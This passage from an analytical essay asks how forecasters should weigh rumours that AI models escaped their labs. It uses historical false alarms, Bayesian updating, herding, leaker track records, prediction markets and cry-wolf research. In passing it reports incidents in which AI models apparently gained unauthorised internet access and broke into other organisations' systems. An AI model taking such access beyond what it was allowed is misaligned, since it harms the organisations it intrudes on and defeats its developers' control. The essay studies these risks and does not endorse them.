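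The same difficulty arises when an AI lab holds back a model. If no disaster follows, its supporters can credit the precaution and its critics can say there was never a danger. In 2000, people could at least compare organisations that had prepared with some that hadn't. Outsiders could make a similar comparison if a competitor released an equally capable model without the precautions.

### Black holes at CERN

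In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that CERN was about to start near Geneva. They feared it might create a small black hole that would swallow the Earth. Some speculative theories allowed the machine to make tiny black holes, though physicists expected these to evaporate at once.

CERN's scientists argued that the collider would be safe even if black holes didn't evaporate, because cosmic rays with higher energies have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. Critics found a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would shoot straight through the planet, but one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap even fast black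 holes. Astronomers can see very old stars of these types, so dangerous black holes of this kind can't be forming in them.

The stars also help with an extreme version of the selection problem. A list of past warnings that the world would end can contain only false ones, because nobody would be left to add a true one. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but people could still notice if a star had disappeared.

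Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that such a calculation is only as good as the argument behind it:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is about one in 10 million. That is a hundred times the argument's own estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. In CERN's case, several independent arguments supported the same conclusion, which makes it less likely that they are all flawed.

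The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the physics. Many people feared 10 September 2008, when the first beams went round the ring, but no beams collided that day. High-energy collisions began in March 2010 and did no harm. The alarm took up some lawyers' time and led to a safety review, but had few other consequences.

### How institutions enlarge and shrink hazards

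In these cases, the size of a hazard had little connection to the attention it received. In 1988, researchers at Clark University and the institute Decision Research proposed the social amplification of risk framework to describe this. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) explain in *The social amplification of risk framework* that news of a hazard passes through "amplification stations", such as scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaigners and groups of friends. Each station lets through only part of what it receives, interprets that part and attaches its own values. The signal grows stronger when there is more information about the hazard, when people dispute or dramatise the facts, or when the hazard comes to symbolise something else.

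Stations can also weaken a signal. Smoking, car accidents and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, have all received less concern than experts thought they deserved. In Sverdlovsk, Soviet officials played down a deadly hazard at home while the American government publicised it abroad. In Seattle, by contrast, newspapers and a mayor's telegram amplified concern about a hazard that didn't exist.

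The reactions then have effects of their own, which the researchers call ripples, including lost sales, new regulation and distrust of other technologies. In British workshops about removing carbon dioxide from the air, participants kept bringing up fracking for gas, an unrelated technology. "But they told us it was safe" was a common complaint. A mishandled incident at one AI lab could plausibly harm other labs in the same way.

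Critics of the framework object that it assumes experts know the correct size of a risk, which the public then distorts. Sverdlovsk fits that assumption poorly, since the experts disagreed for more than a decade. Critics also argue that the framework explains events only after they have happened. For example, an analyst could have attributed a lasting uproar over the Hugging Face break-in to the dramatic headlines about rogue models, or a loss of interest within a week to the incident's technical complexity. Kasperson and colleagues accept that the framework is not a predictive theory. Researchers could make it more testable by measuring the volume and drama of early coverage and using them to forecast public concern before anyone surveys it.

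In 2020 the psychologist Amy Orben described a different pattern, the Sisyphean cycle of technology panics. It begins when a new technology becomes popular, especially with the young, and people worry about its effects on them. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, with no shared theory and few methods carried over from research on the last technology. Before they reach firm conclusions, people have moved on to worrying about a newer technology. In 1941 a researcher reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime stories. People later had similar worries about television, video games and smartphones.

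Orben complains that research arrives too late to help. The cycle would run the same way whether or not a technology was harmful, so it doesn't prove that the next worry is baseless. The cycle also fits escape claims less well than worries about chatbots and children, because an intrusion into a company's servers either happened or didn't, while the effects of a technology like radio on children are gradual and hard to measure.

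### Which case is most like an AI escape?

The cases differ in four ways that affect how easily outsiders could judge the alarm: whether they could inspect the technology, whether its developer gained from alarm, whether any harm would be visible, and whether the technology was still changing.

| Case | Could outsiders inspect it? | Did the developer gain from alarm? | Would harm be visible? | Was the technology still changing? |
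|---|---|---|---|---|
| War of the Worlds | Yes | Perhaps, through publicity | Yes | Yes |
| Seattle windscreens | The glass, but not the bomb tests | No | Yes | Yes, bombs were growing |
| Sverdlovsk | No, for 13 years | No | The deaths, but not their cause | Hardly |
| Morris worm | Yes, within days | No | Yes, at once | Yes |
| Michelangelo | Experts could | No, but antivirus firms did | Yes, on a known date | Yes |
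| Year 2000 bug | Owners of the software could | Repair firms did | Mostly, around a known date | No, the faulty code was old |
| Large Hadron Collider | Yes, in published physics | No | Yes | No |
| AI escape claims | Rarely, unless the lab agrees | Possibly | Often not | Yes, quickly |

The Morris worm most resembles what AI agents did in July 2026, because it went further than its author intended and ended up on other people's computers. But people didn't have to rely on rumours about the worm for long, since it disabled thousands of machines and each victim had a copy to study. The victims that Anthropic contacted, by contrast, hadn't noticed anything.

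The Large Hadron Collider is a poor comparison for AI, although people may cite it whenever someone predicts that a machine will end the world. CERN could cite billions of years of natural collisions as evidence that the collider was safe. AI labs have no equivalent record, because language models don't occur in nature.

Sverdlovsk is the closest match to a rumour that an AI lab has not confirmed. The evidence was inside a closed site whose owner had reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders had partial accounts from former insiders and traces visible from a distance, and the rumour mixed a correct central claim with wrong details. The case is a warning against rejecting an escape claim because its numbers are inflated, or accepting a denial because the sceptics are respectable.

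The comparison fails in some important ways. The Soviet Union admitted nothing for 13 years, while OpenAI identified its own models within a week of Hugging Face's announcement and let in outside investigators the following month. AI labs also face customers, courts and competitors that a Soviet weapons laboratory didn't have to worry about.

Motives differ too. Compound 19 had nothing to gain from stories about its anthrax, so an admission of a leak was easy to believe. An AI lab's admission can also serve as advertising, and people have suspected labs of this at least since OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019. In this respect the labs are more like McAfee, who sold protection against the danger he described. But an escape also exposes a lab to lawsuits and regulation, risks that McAfee did not face from the Michelangelo virus.

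The anthrax was also much the same in 1992 as in 1979, so investigators could settle the question once. AI models change every few months, so a claim that is false of one model may be true of its successor. Smith worried in 1992 that the hype over Michelangelo would lead journalists to ignore more destructive viruses later. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

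## How a forecaster should weigh a rumour

How often similar rumours have been true is a better starting point for judging a new rumour than how plausible it sounds, which people often rely on. That frequency depends on who passes such rumours on and whether those people can check them.

### How often rumours are true

Caplow (1947), in *Rumors in War*, found that many rumours among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War became more accurate as they spread. The same story circulated repeatedly within a regiment, so soldiers had several chances to correct it, though they did distort numbers. In Allport and Postman's laboratory chains, by contrast, each volunteer heard the story once and couldn't ask questions.

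Workplace rumours also seem to be right often. DiFonzo and Bordia asked employees and public relations professionals about rumours they had heard at work, and Rochester Institute of Technology's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them* summarises the result as "95 percent accurate". It is unclear whether this means that 95% of the rumours were true or that a typical rumour was 95% right. The figure is probably too high, because participants were reporting their own experience and people may remember rumours that came true better than those that didn't.

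*Rumors during organizational change* explains why some workplaces are good at sorting true rumours from false ones. Employees badly want the facts when their jobs are at stake, and they can often ask someone who knows. They also deal with the same colleagues every day, so anyone who keeps spreading false stories loses the others' trust. People are less accurate when they pass on a rumour to please friends, take revenge or feel better about themselves.

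Rumours are less reliable when strangers read them in the news. In *Rumor Has It*, Ahern and Sosyura traced 501 newspaper rumours about company takeovers back to the article that started each one. Only a third of the companies received a public bid within a year. Some of the other rumours may have described real talks that collapsed in private.

An even smaller share of rumours proved true when the World Health Organization (WHO) investigated rumours of bird flu in early 2004. *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* (Samaan, Patel and colleagues, 2005) reports that WHO staff collected 40 rumours in about five weeks and asked national health authorities to check each one, and that nine were true.

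| Rumours | True | Test of truth |
|---|---|---|
| In workplaces | About 95% | Participants' own judgement |
| Company takeovers, 2000–2011 | 167 of 501 (33%) | A public bid within a year |
| Bird flu in animals, 2004 | 8 of 16 (50%) | Official investigation |
| Bird flu in people, 2004 | 1 of 24 (4%) | Official investigation |

The two bird flu rates come from the same weeks and the same investigators. They differ so much because this strain normally infected only birds. A forecaster who used the overall rate of 23% would have given too little weight to rumours of dead chickens and too much to rumours of sick tourists. Similarly, a single accuracy rate for "AI rumours" would be of little use even if someone had calculated it, because it would combine rumours about product launches with rumours about models copying themselves across the internet.

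Ahern and Sosyura also found that takeover rumours were more often true if the article gave a price, discussed possible bidders or reported that talks were at an advanced stage. Older reporters and specialists in the company's industry were more often right too. Rumours about famous companies were less likely to come true, perhaps because newspapers will print a weaker story if many people want to read it. This is a reason to be cautious about stories on OpenAI, which is also famous.

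Words such as "maybe" and "appears" were also a bad sign in these articles. But *Rumors during organizational change* found that people in workplaces who are honestly trying to find the facts are more likely to admit that they aren't sure. The two findings are compatible, because a reporter who writes "maybe" has probably failed to find a good source, while a colleague who says it may just be careful. Specific details are a good sign from a reporter whose career would suffer if they were wrong, but a weaker one from an anonymous poster, who can invent a server name in seconds.

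### Updating on a report

Bayes' rule combines a starting estimate with new evidence. When the estimate is written as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

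Suppose there is a rumour that a particular lab's model reached the internet from a closed test environment last weekend, and a forecaster initially gives it a 2% chance of being true. A reporter then publishes a story citing an employee of the lab. The forecaster estimates a 30% chance of such a story if the claim were true and a 3% chance if it were false, a ratio of 10. The odds rise from 1:49 to 10:49, a probability of about 17%.

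The next day a cloud company, which has not seen the story, announces that it noticed strange traffic from the lab that weekend. The forecaster gives this a ratio of 5. The odds are now 50 to 49, so the claim is about as likely to be true as false.

Now suppose that the cloud company never makes its announcement, but five popular accounts repeat the reporter's story. They would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so each post should have a ratio of 1, which leaves the estimate at 17%. Giving each post even a modest ratio of 3 would multiply the odds by 3 five times, from 10:49 to 2,430:49, and wrongly raise the estimate to about 98%.

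| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Reporter's story (×10) | 10 to 49 | 17% |
| Story and independent announcement (×10 × 5) | 50 to 49 | About 50% |
| Story and five copies, wrongly counted (×10 × 3⁵) | 2,430 to 49 | 98% |

In practice, reports are often partly independent. If a second reporter interviews the same employee, that adds some evidence, because another professional has found the employee believable, but less than an interview with a different employee would. For any new post, a forecaster can ask how likely it is that the post would exist if the claim were false.

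The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. The reporter's story would raise an estimate from 20% to 71%, but from 0.1% to only 1%. Labs have confirmed unplanned internet access, but not a model copying itself out of a lab on its own initiative, so it makes sense to start with a fairly high estimate for the first and a very low one for the second. If a rumour makes both claims, the forecaster should estimate them separately.

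All these numbers are guesses, and sometimes they are too uncertain to be worth writing down. *My current LK99 questions*, a LessWrong forum post about a disputed scientific discovery, was meant to include an explicit calculation of this kind, but its writer gave up on the numbers after realising how uncertain some of the most important ones were. Even without written numbers, thinking in likelihood ratios helps people avoid counting the same evidence twice.

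An unlikely claim can still be worth acting on. If the claim has a 17% chance of being true, a company that shares systems with the lab could sensibly replace its passwords that afternoon.

### Herding

People can also overcount evidence by copying each other's decisions and ignoring their own information, which economists call an informational cascade, or herding. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when everyone is perfectly rational.

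In a simple version of their model, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and people decide one after another whether to accept it. Each person has a private clue that is right two times in three. They see what everyone before them decided, but not the clues behind those decisions. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own clue.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the process with an example. Ann and Bob each have a clue in favour of a claim and accept it. Carol's clue is against it, but she can work out that both of theirs were in favour, so she accepts it too. Dan, who comes next, realises that Carol would have accepted the claim whatever her clue was. He therefore learns nothing from her decision and is in the same position as she was, so he accepts the claim, and so does everyone after him.

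The chance that the first two people both have correct clues is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The chance that both are wrong is 1/9. In the remaining cases their clues cancel out and the process starts again with the next two people. A correct herd is therefore four times as likely as a wrong one, so one herd in five settles on the wrong answer. In the original 1992 model, undecided people toss a coin instead of following their own clue, which raises the share of wrong herds to two in seven.

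A herd that is wrong one time in five does better than a person judging alone, who is wrong one time in three. But a large group would almost always reach the right answer if everyone could see everyone else's clues, and in the herd thousands of those clues go unused.

In this model, a herd of a thousand people who accept a claim is no better evidence than a herd of three. Both have a likelihood ratio of 4, because everyone after the second person is only following. One new public clue against the claim, no better than anyone else's, can break the herd. The next person with a private clue against the claim then has two clues on each side and follows their own.

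A herd is less reliable when the first person is slightly better informed than the rest. If everyone knows that Ann's clue is a little more reliable than theirs, Bob defers to her, and the whole herd depends on one clue instead of two. A leaker with a large following could have the same effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 review mentions a remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior ones couldn't defer to the senior ones. A forecaster can get a similar benefit by writing down an estimate before looking at anyone else's.

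The model assumes that people see only each other's decisions. That assumption fits reposts well but not discussions where people explain their reasons and link to documents, so those discussions deserve more weight than the number of people who believe the rumour.

### Leakers and their records

A rumour from a leaker with a good record deserves a higher likelihood ratio, but a record can easily look better than it is. In 2023 an anonymous account called Jimmy Apples started a rumour that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally. Jorterder (2023) investigated the account in the LessWrong post *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally* and concluded that it belonged to a credible insider.

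A commenter doubted the account's successes. The account deleted its posts every few months, so much of the evidence for them came from other people's copies. The commenter thought a trick common among sports fans on Twitter could explain some of the rest. The comment doesn't describe the trick, but one well-known version is to post many different scores before a match and delete the wrong ones afterwards. The commenter also didn't think the claim that GPT-5 had finished training in October 2022 should count as a success.

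That claim now looks very unlikely, since OpenAI released GPT-5 only in August 2025. The AGI claim also looks wrong, for the same reasons as the similar rumour that Altman denied in January 2025. This doesn't prove that Jimmy Apples had no inside sources, because an insider can exaggerate, joke or misunderstand. So a forecaster who concludes that a leaker is an insider still needs other evidence before believing a particular leak.

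Leakers can make their record look better by deleting wrong predictions. A leaker who makes 40 predictions and gets 10 right has a success rate of 25%. If the leaker then deletes 25 of the 30 wrong ones, new followers see 10 correct predictions out of 15, or 67%.

Some leakers will look good by chance even if they never delete a wrong guess. Suppose 1,000 accounts each guess the months of three releases, with a one-in-ten chance of being right each time. On average, one of them will get all three right, and people will hear about that one.

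Vague predictions earn too much credit. Followers of the Bulgarian mystic Baba Vanga believe she foresaw the attacks of 11 September 2001, because she reportedly warned that "steel birds" would attack Americans. "Something big is coming this week" is similarly easy to fulfil in an industry that constantly releases products. If an insider would be right 90% of the time and a guesser 60%, the insider is only 1.5 times as likely to be right, so a success is weak evidence of inside knowledge. Naming the correct day in a 30-day month is much stronger evidence, because a guesser would do so only about 3% of the time.

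A fair record of a leaker's predictions would include all of them, each saved by someone else with a deadline and a clear test of success. Forecasters often summarise such records with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Someone who always claims to be 90% sure but is right 60% of the time scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. Leakers rarely give probabilities, but it seems fair to treat a flat statement as a claim of at least 90%.

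The leaker's track record should also cover the same subject as the rumour. Many people at a lab, including marketing staff, may know a launch date weeks in advance, while only a few security engineers may know about an escape. Being right about ten launches is therefore weak evidence that a leaker would hear about an escape.

### Prediction markets and the superconductor

A prediction market is supposed to solve some of these problems by making people bet on their beliefs. Traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents for a one-dollar payout implies a probability of roughly 40%. Anyone who thinks the price is too high or too low can trade to correct it, and makes money if they are right.

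Relying on prediction markets worked badly in the summer of 2023, when Korean researchers claimed that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature, meaning it would carry electricity without resistance. The Intrinsic Perspective's *LK-99 as a cautionary tale for prediction markets* compares market prices with posts on Twitter. On 25 July, a post by Alex Kaplan, who ran a frozen coffee company and had a physics degree, made LK-99 famous. The same day, a new market on Manifold, a site that uses play money, briefly rose to almost 90%. At 10:52 pm on 31 July, Kaplan posted about a theoretical paper that seemed to support the claim. By 11 pm, the price had reached 66%.

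Few traders could have read and understood the new paper in eight minutes. They were probably reacting to the post, or to each other.

Traders made the mistake even when they were betting real money. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), prices on the real-money sites Polymarket and Kalshi reached the 40s or 50s. By 28 August, after laboratories had failed to reproduce the result, they had fallen to between 5% and 10%. The main market on Manifold eventually resolved to "no".

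Scientists often announce room-temperature superconductors and later retract the claim, and experts mostly advised caution about LK-99 at the time. These facts are better evidence that a price of 50% was a mistake than the outcome is, since a 50% forecast isn't necessarily wrong when the event doesn't happen. The blog also found that the largest bets against LK-99 on Manifold came from people with excellent forecasting records and the largest bets in favour came from unknown users, but there weren't enough experienced traders to outweigh the enthusiasts. The blog's author bet against LK-99 with play money and $100 of real money, and regretted making only $30.

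The blog had been much more positive four weeks earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody's Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* reported on 31 July that two large markets were within one percentage point of each other, and took this as a sign that they were working. But agreement between markets is strong evidence only if their traders have different information. These traders were apparently reading the same posts, so the second market added little evidence, like the copied reports in the invented example.

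The forecasting site Metaculus gave a much lower figure that day, probably because its question was different. The two large markets were about whether any attempt to reproduce the result would succeed, while the Metaculus question was about the first attempt. A forecaster needs to read a market's rules before quoting its price as the probability that a rumour is true.

### AGI forecasts and the Q* reports

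LK-99 traders learned within weeks that they had been too optimistic, but forecasts of when AGI will arrive can stay wrong for years because nobody knows the answer yet. The November 2023 reports about OpenAI's Q* project are an example of a rumour that should have moved those forecasts a little.

Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, then heard about a leaked letter warning about a model that could do grade-school mathematics. If the leak was 1.5 times as likely in a world where AGI would arrive by 2030 as in one where it would not, the estimate should have risen to about 14%. Raising it to 40% would have required a ratio of 6, which is high for a letter that the reporters had not seen.

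Comparing forecasts from before and after the Q* reports can't show how much the reports changed them. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman less than a week earlier, and forecasters may have been reacting to that. News stories may also bring new people to a forecasting site, which can change the average forecast even if no one changes their mind.

Claims of a room-temperature superconductor have a terrible record, but claims that AI is about to improve have a much better one, so LK-99 is not a reason to heavily discount every exciting rumour about AI. Astral Codex Ten's August 2023 post also relays a review by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt of two years of forecasts about AI progress. The Metaculus forecasts did well, but forecasters on another site, Hypermind, had significantly underestimated progress on a test of general knowledge. A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good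 records on other questions, had probably underestimated AI progress too. The Q* rumour was also right about mathematical reasoning.

### Traders with inside knowledge

Some people who bet on questions about AI companies already know the answer. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes how, in May 2023, insiders trading with play money on Manifold revealed a forthcoming public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI.

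OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. According to a February 2026 Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the company had not revealed the person's name or trades. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* covers a wider analysis that identified 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets (accounts for holding cryptocurrency). The positions included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

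The most striking example concerned OpenAI's web browser. In the hours before its launch in October 2025, 13 new wallets bet a total of more than $309,000, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). Another account made over $16,000 by betting that Altman would return as chief executive, and then stopped trading. That bet could have been a lucky guess, but luck is a less likely explanation for 13 new accounts appearing just before a launch.

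A sudden price rise in a prediction market on an AI release is worth taking seriously, particularly if no new rumour explains it. If a leaker has just posted, the rise may only reflect the post, and counting both would count the same evidence twice. Traders may also have started the rumour themselves, since someone who owns "yes" shares can profit from a false story by selling before the truth comes out.

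Traders who copy an insider's bet can make it look as if many people have inside information. In August 2026 the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit group, published a study of suspicious bets on Polymarket. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) reports that 152 wallets had made $8 million on military markets, winning 97.2% of the time. That rate was high partly because the researchers had selected wallets that placed a successful long-shot bet. David Szakonyi, the group's co-founder, warned that large traders and bots often copy unusual bets, so some of the apparent insiders may have been followers.

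Prediction markets are probably less informative about escapes than about releases. Few employees would know about an escape, so a suspicious bet could easily identify the person who placed it. The bet would also pay out only if the escape became public before the market closed, which might depend on the bettor's employer. A quiet market is therefore weak evidence that no escape has happened.

### When silence counts as evidence

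Silence is evidence against a claim only if someone would probably have spoken up by now if it were true. Bayes' rule applies to silence as it does to any other evidence.

Suppose the forecaster is at 17% after the reporter's story, and a week passes with no further news. A lab might easily need longer than a week to investigate an escape. If there is an 80% chance of a quiet week when the claim is true and a 98% chance when it is false, the ratio is about 0.8, and the estimate falls only to 14%. But if the rumour were that a model had disabled thousands of companies' computers, there might be only a 2% chance that nobody would complain for a week if it were true. The same silence would then reduce the estimate from 17% to less than 1%.

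The bird flu investigation shows how silence can be informative. WHO took an average of 2.7 days to confirm true rumours, and never more than five. It took an average of 9.3 days to refute false ones, and one took 26. Any rumour still unconfirmed by the sixth day was false. People could learn almost nothing from the lack of a refutation in the first few days, since it often takes longer to show that something didn't happen.

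That silence was informative because WHO was asking about every rumour, and health authorities had to show that they had investigated. AI labs face nothing so systematic. Anthropic's intrusion of April 2026 went unnoticed for about three months, so in May, silence from the company and its victims would have been almost no evidence against an intrusion.

### Making an escape claim checkable

A rumour that "an AI has escaped" can survive indefinitely because nothing would count as disproving it. Writing it as a prediction market question forces people to decide what they mean. Polymarket's LK-99 question is a useful model. It would resolve to "yes" if independent researchers reproduced the original results at least twice by 31 December 2023, and to "no" otherwise.

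An equivalent question about an escape might be, "By 30 June 2027, will the lab, a regulator or an affected organisation publicly confirm that one of the lab's models gained unauthorised internet access from a test environment in November 2026?" A real version would name the lab and someone to settle disputes, and specify whether the lab's own confirmation is enough without logs or an outside investigation.

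The word "escape" is best avoided because people can disagree about what counts as one. In December 2025, Time magazine named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. People had bet $55 million on Polymarket and $19 million on Kalshi on options such as "AI" and individual executives. *The limits of prediction markets* (Lockwood, 2026) describes the resulting argument over which bets should pay out. A market on whether Claude had "escaped" could have caused a similar dispute after Anthropic's disclosure, because the company itself had given the models internet access by mistake.

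The deadline for a forecasting question should allow for slow discovery. A one-month limit would have produced a "no" for Anthropic's April intrusion, although the intrusion was real. A longer limit reduces this problem but delays the answer.

Even with a good deadline, a prediction market's price reflects the probability that someone will confirm the event in time, not the probability that it happened. If a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model escaped, and a 60% chance that a real escape would become public by the deadline, the right price is 30%. Anyone who reads that price as the chance of an escape will underestimate it, most of all for the labs that are best at keeping secrets.

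## What rumours and false alarms do to public trust

People who hear repeated false alarms may ignore the next warning, even when the danger is real. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Studies of storms and laboratory threats suggest that the effect is usually modest, and that people forgive a false alarm fairly easily if they understand why it happened. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for warnings about AI. American surveys from 2026 show growing unease about the technology, but none can show how much of it comes from rumours.

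### How large is the cry-wolf effect?

In *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz (1984) describes experiments in which volunteers expected an electric shock. When the experimenters cancelled the threat and later repeated it, the volunteers reacted with less fear the second time. In one version, three warnings led up to the shock over three minutes, and volunteers could protect themselves at any point before it. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz then put volunteers under time pressure to try to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on behaviour, since someone can feel calmer about a warning and still take precautions.

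It is hard to say how well this applies outside the laboratory. The people who threatened the volunteers with a shock also controlled it, whereas a forecaster has no control over a tornado. An AI lab is somewhere in between, because it at least partly controls the models it warns about.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado. Between 1986 and 2004, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher ratios, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%.

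Simmons and Sutter inferred this serious effect from casualties and did not observe anyone ignoring a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways they didn't account for. They found that longer advance notice prevented about as many deaths as false alarms caused, so the weather service couldn't reduce casualties just by warning more or less readily.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the idea in a controlled experiment, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. LeClerc (2014) gives the details in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided whether to salt the roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer program advised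 them, and the researchers varied how cautious it was. Some students also saw the probability of frost. The analysis covered 354 students, who rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6.

| Program advised salt if the chance of frost was at least | False alarms | Freezing nights without advice to salt | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
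| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust generally rose slightly as false alarms became rarer. It was about 0.3 points higher for the least cautious program than for the most cautious one among students who saw only the advice, and about 0.6 points higher among those who also saw the probability. Students were most likely to follow the two programs in the middle. The least cautious program gave the fewest false alarms but missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, which may be why students followed it less.

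Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which modestly reduced false alarms, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Showing the probability at the 20% threshold improved compliance and decisions, though the gain in trust could have been due to chance.

LeClerc and Joslyn considered the cry-wolf effect moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. But every version of the program in their experiment was wrong more than half the time when it advised salting roads, so the results can't show what happens when a source that people consider reliable starts raising false alarms.

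### When people forgive a false alarm

*False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones. If people understand why an alarm was false, their response to the next warning usually doesn't fall. Field research that LeClerc reviews supports this. Most people who evacuate unnecessarily before a hurricane will evacuate again in a later emergency, and people tolerate false alarms better when they can recognise the cause.

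False alarms are harder to forgive when they are repeated. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town in Washington state where an evacuation siren kept going off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody else coming. One resident still expected to feel "that rush of panic" at the next siren, but planned to wait to find out whether it was real. The false alarms had changed her plans more than her fear, which is the difference Breznitz was trying to isolate.

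Official warnings may not be the main cause of this fatigue. Mackie also studied Australians in bushfire-prone areas, and Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* summarises the results. Fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and fell as it went on. Mackie linked this to unofficial warnings, such as winter media reports about the fires to come.

If the same is true of AI, labs could lose credibility over false alarms that others raised. OpenAI did not start the rumour that it had secretly built superintelligence, but someone who believed it in January 2025 and felt foolish afterwards might take the company's next warning less seriously.

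### False alarms, near misses and prevented harm

Mackie defines a false alarm as a warning followed by no event. A near miss is an event that came without a warning and could have caused harm, but didn't. People often confuse the two, and they understand "false alarm" in widely different ways. They can also easily mistake a warning that prevented harm for a false alarm, because in both cases they hear a warning and then see nothing happen.

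One version of the fable of the boy who cried wolf is about prevented harm. The boy sees a real wolf, but the noise of the villagers running to help scares it away before they arrive. After this happens several times, they decide he is lying. In the better-known version he is lying, but the villagers find no wolf in either case.

Like the repairs for the year 2000 bug, Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview puts the public in the position of the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", who hear a warning but see no wolf. The September escape at OpenAI is closer to a near miss, since the public had no warning and OpenAI stopped the model. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed the company, which had no warning, so it was neither a near miss nor a false alarm.

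True AI warnings are harder to tell from false ones than true tornado warnings are, for other reasons too. A tornado warning covers a specific place and expires within hours, after which anyone can see whether there was a tornado. A warning that a model could help criminals has no expiry date, and criminals who use the model are unlikely to disclose it. Harm can also stay hidden for months, as it did after Anthropic's April intrusion.

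Many AI warnings are also about harms that probably won't happen. Suppose a lab warns about 20 models and gives each a 10% chance of causing serious harm. If those estimates are right, about 18 of the models will do no serious harm, and there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 will. Many people would count those 18 warnings as false alarms. Mackie compares this to fire insurance, which isn't a waste of money just because the house didn't burn down. But the comparison only helps a lab that stated the probability beforehand, because a lab that said disaster was coming can't claim later that it meant 10%.

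### Fear, distrust and disbelief

Articles about "trust in AI" often combine three attitudes: fear (AI will do harm), distrust (AI companies won't behave responsibly), and disbelief (the companies' warnings of danger are false or exaggerated). The cry-wolf effect is about disbelief, but most surveys measure fear or distrust.

These attitudes don't necessarily rise together. Someone who thinks the labs are reckless may readily believe a lab that admits its model broke into another company, while someone who has no fear of AI may dismiss the same admission as advertising.

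The polling company Morning Consult asked about all three, though it covered disbelief only indirectly. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents the company's survey of 1,048 US adults on 6 May. In the survey, 20% agreed that there was "a real risk" AI companies' products would end human civilisation. Far more were worried about misinformation (39%) and jobs (38%). Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, and 13% that the companies were upfront about limitations and risks.

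Only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so the 12% figure doesn't mean that everyone else distrusts the leaders. At least 60% endorsed neither statement. When asked about particular labs in March and April, 73% had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, and 44% had none on OpenAI.

A third of respondents agreed that AI companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks". The list had no statement that they exaggerate the risks, so the survey can't show which suspicion is more common. But it does show that distrust of a lab can mean believing the danger is worse than the lab admits, so low trust in AI companies is poor evidence that people disbelieve their warnings.

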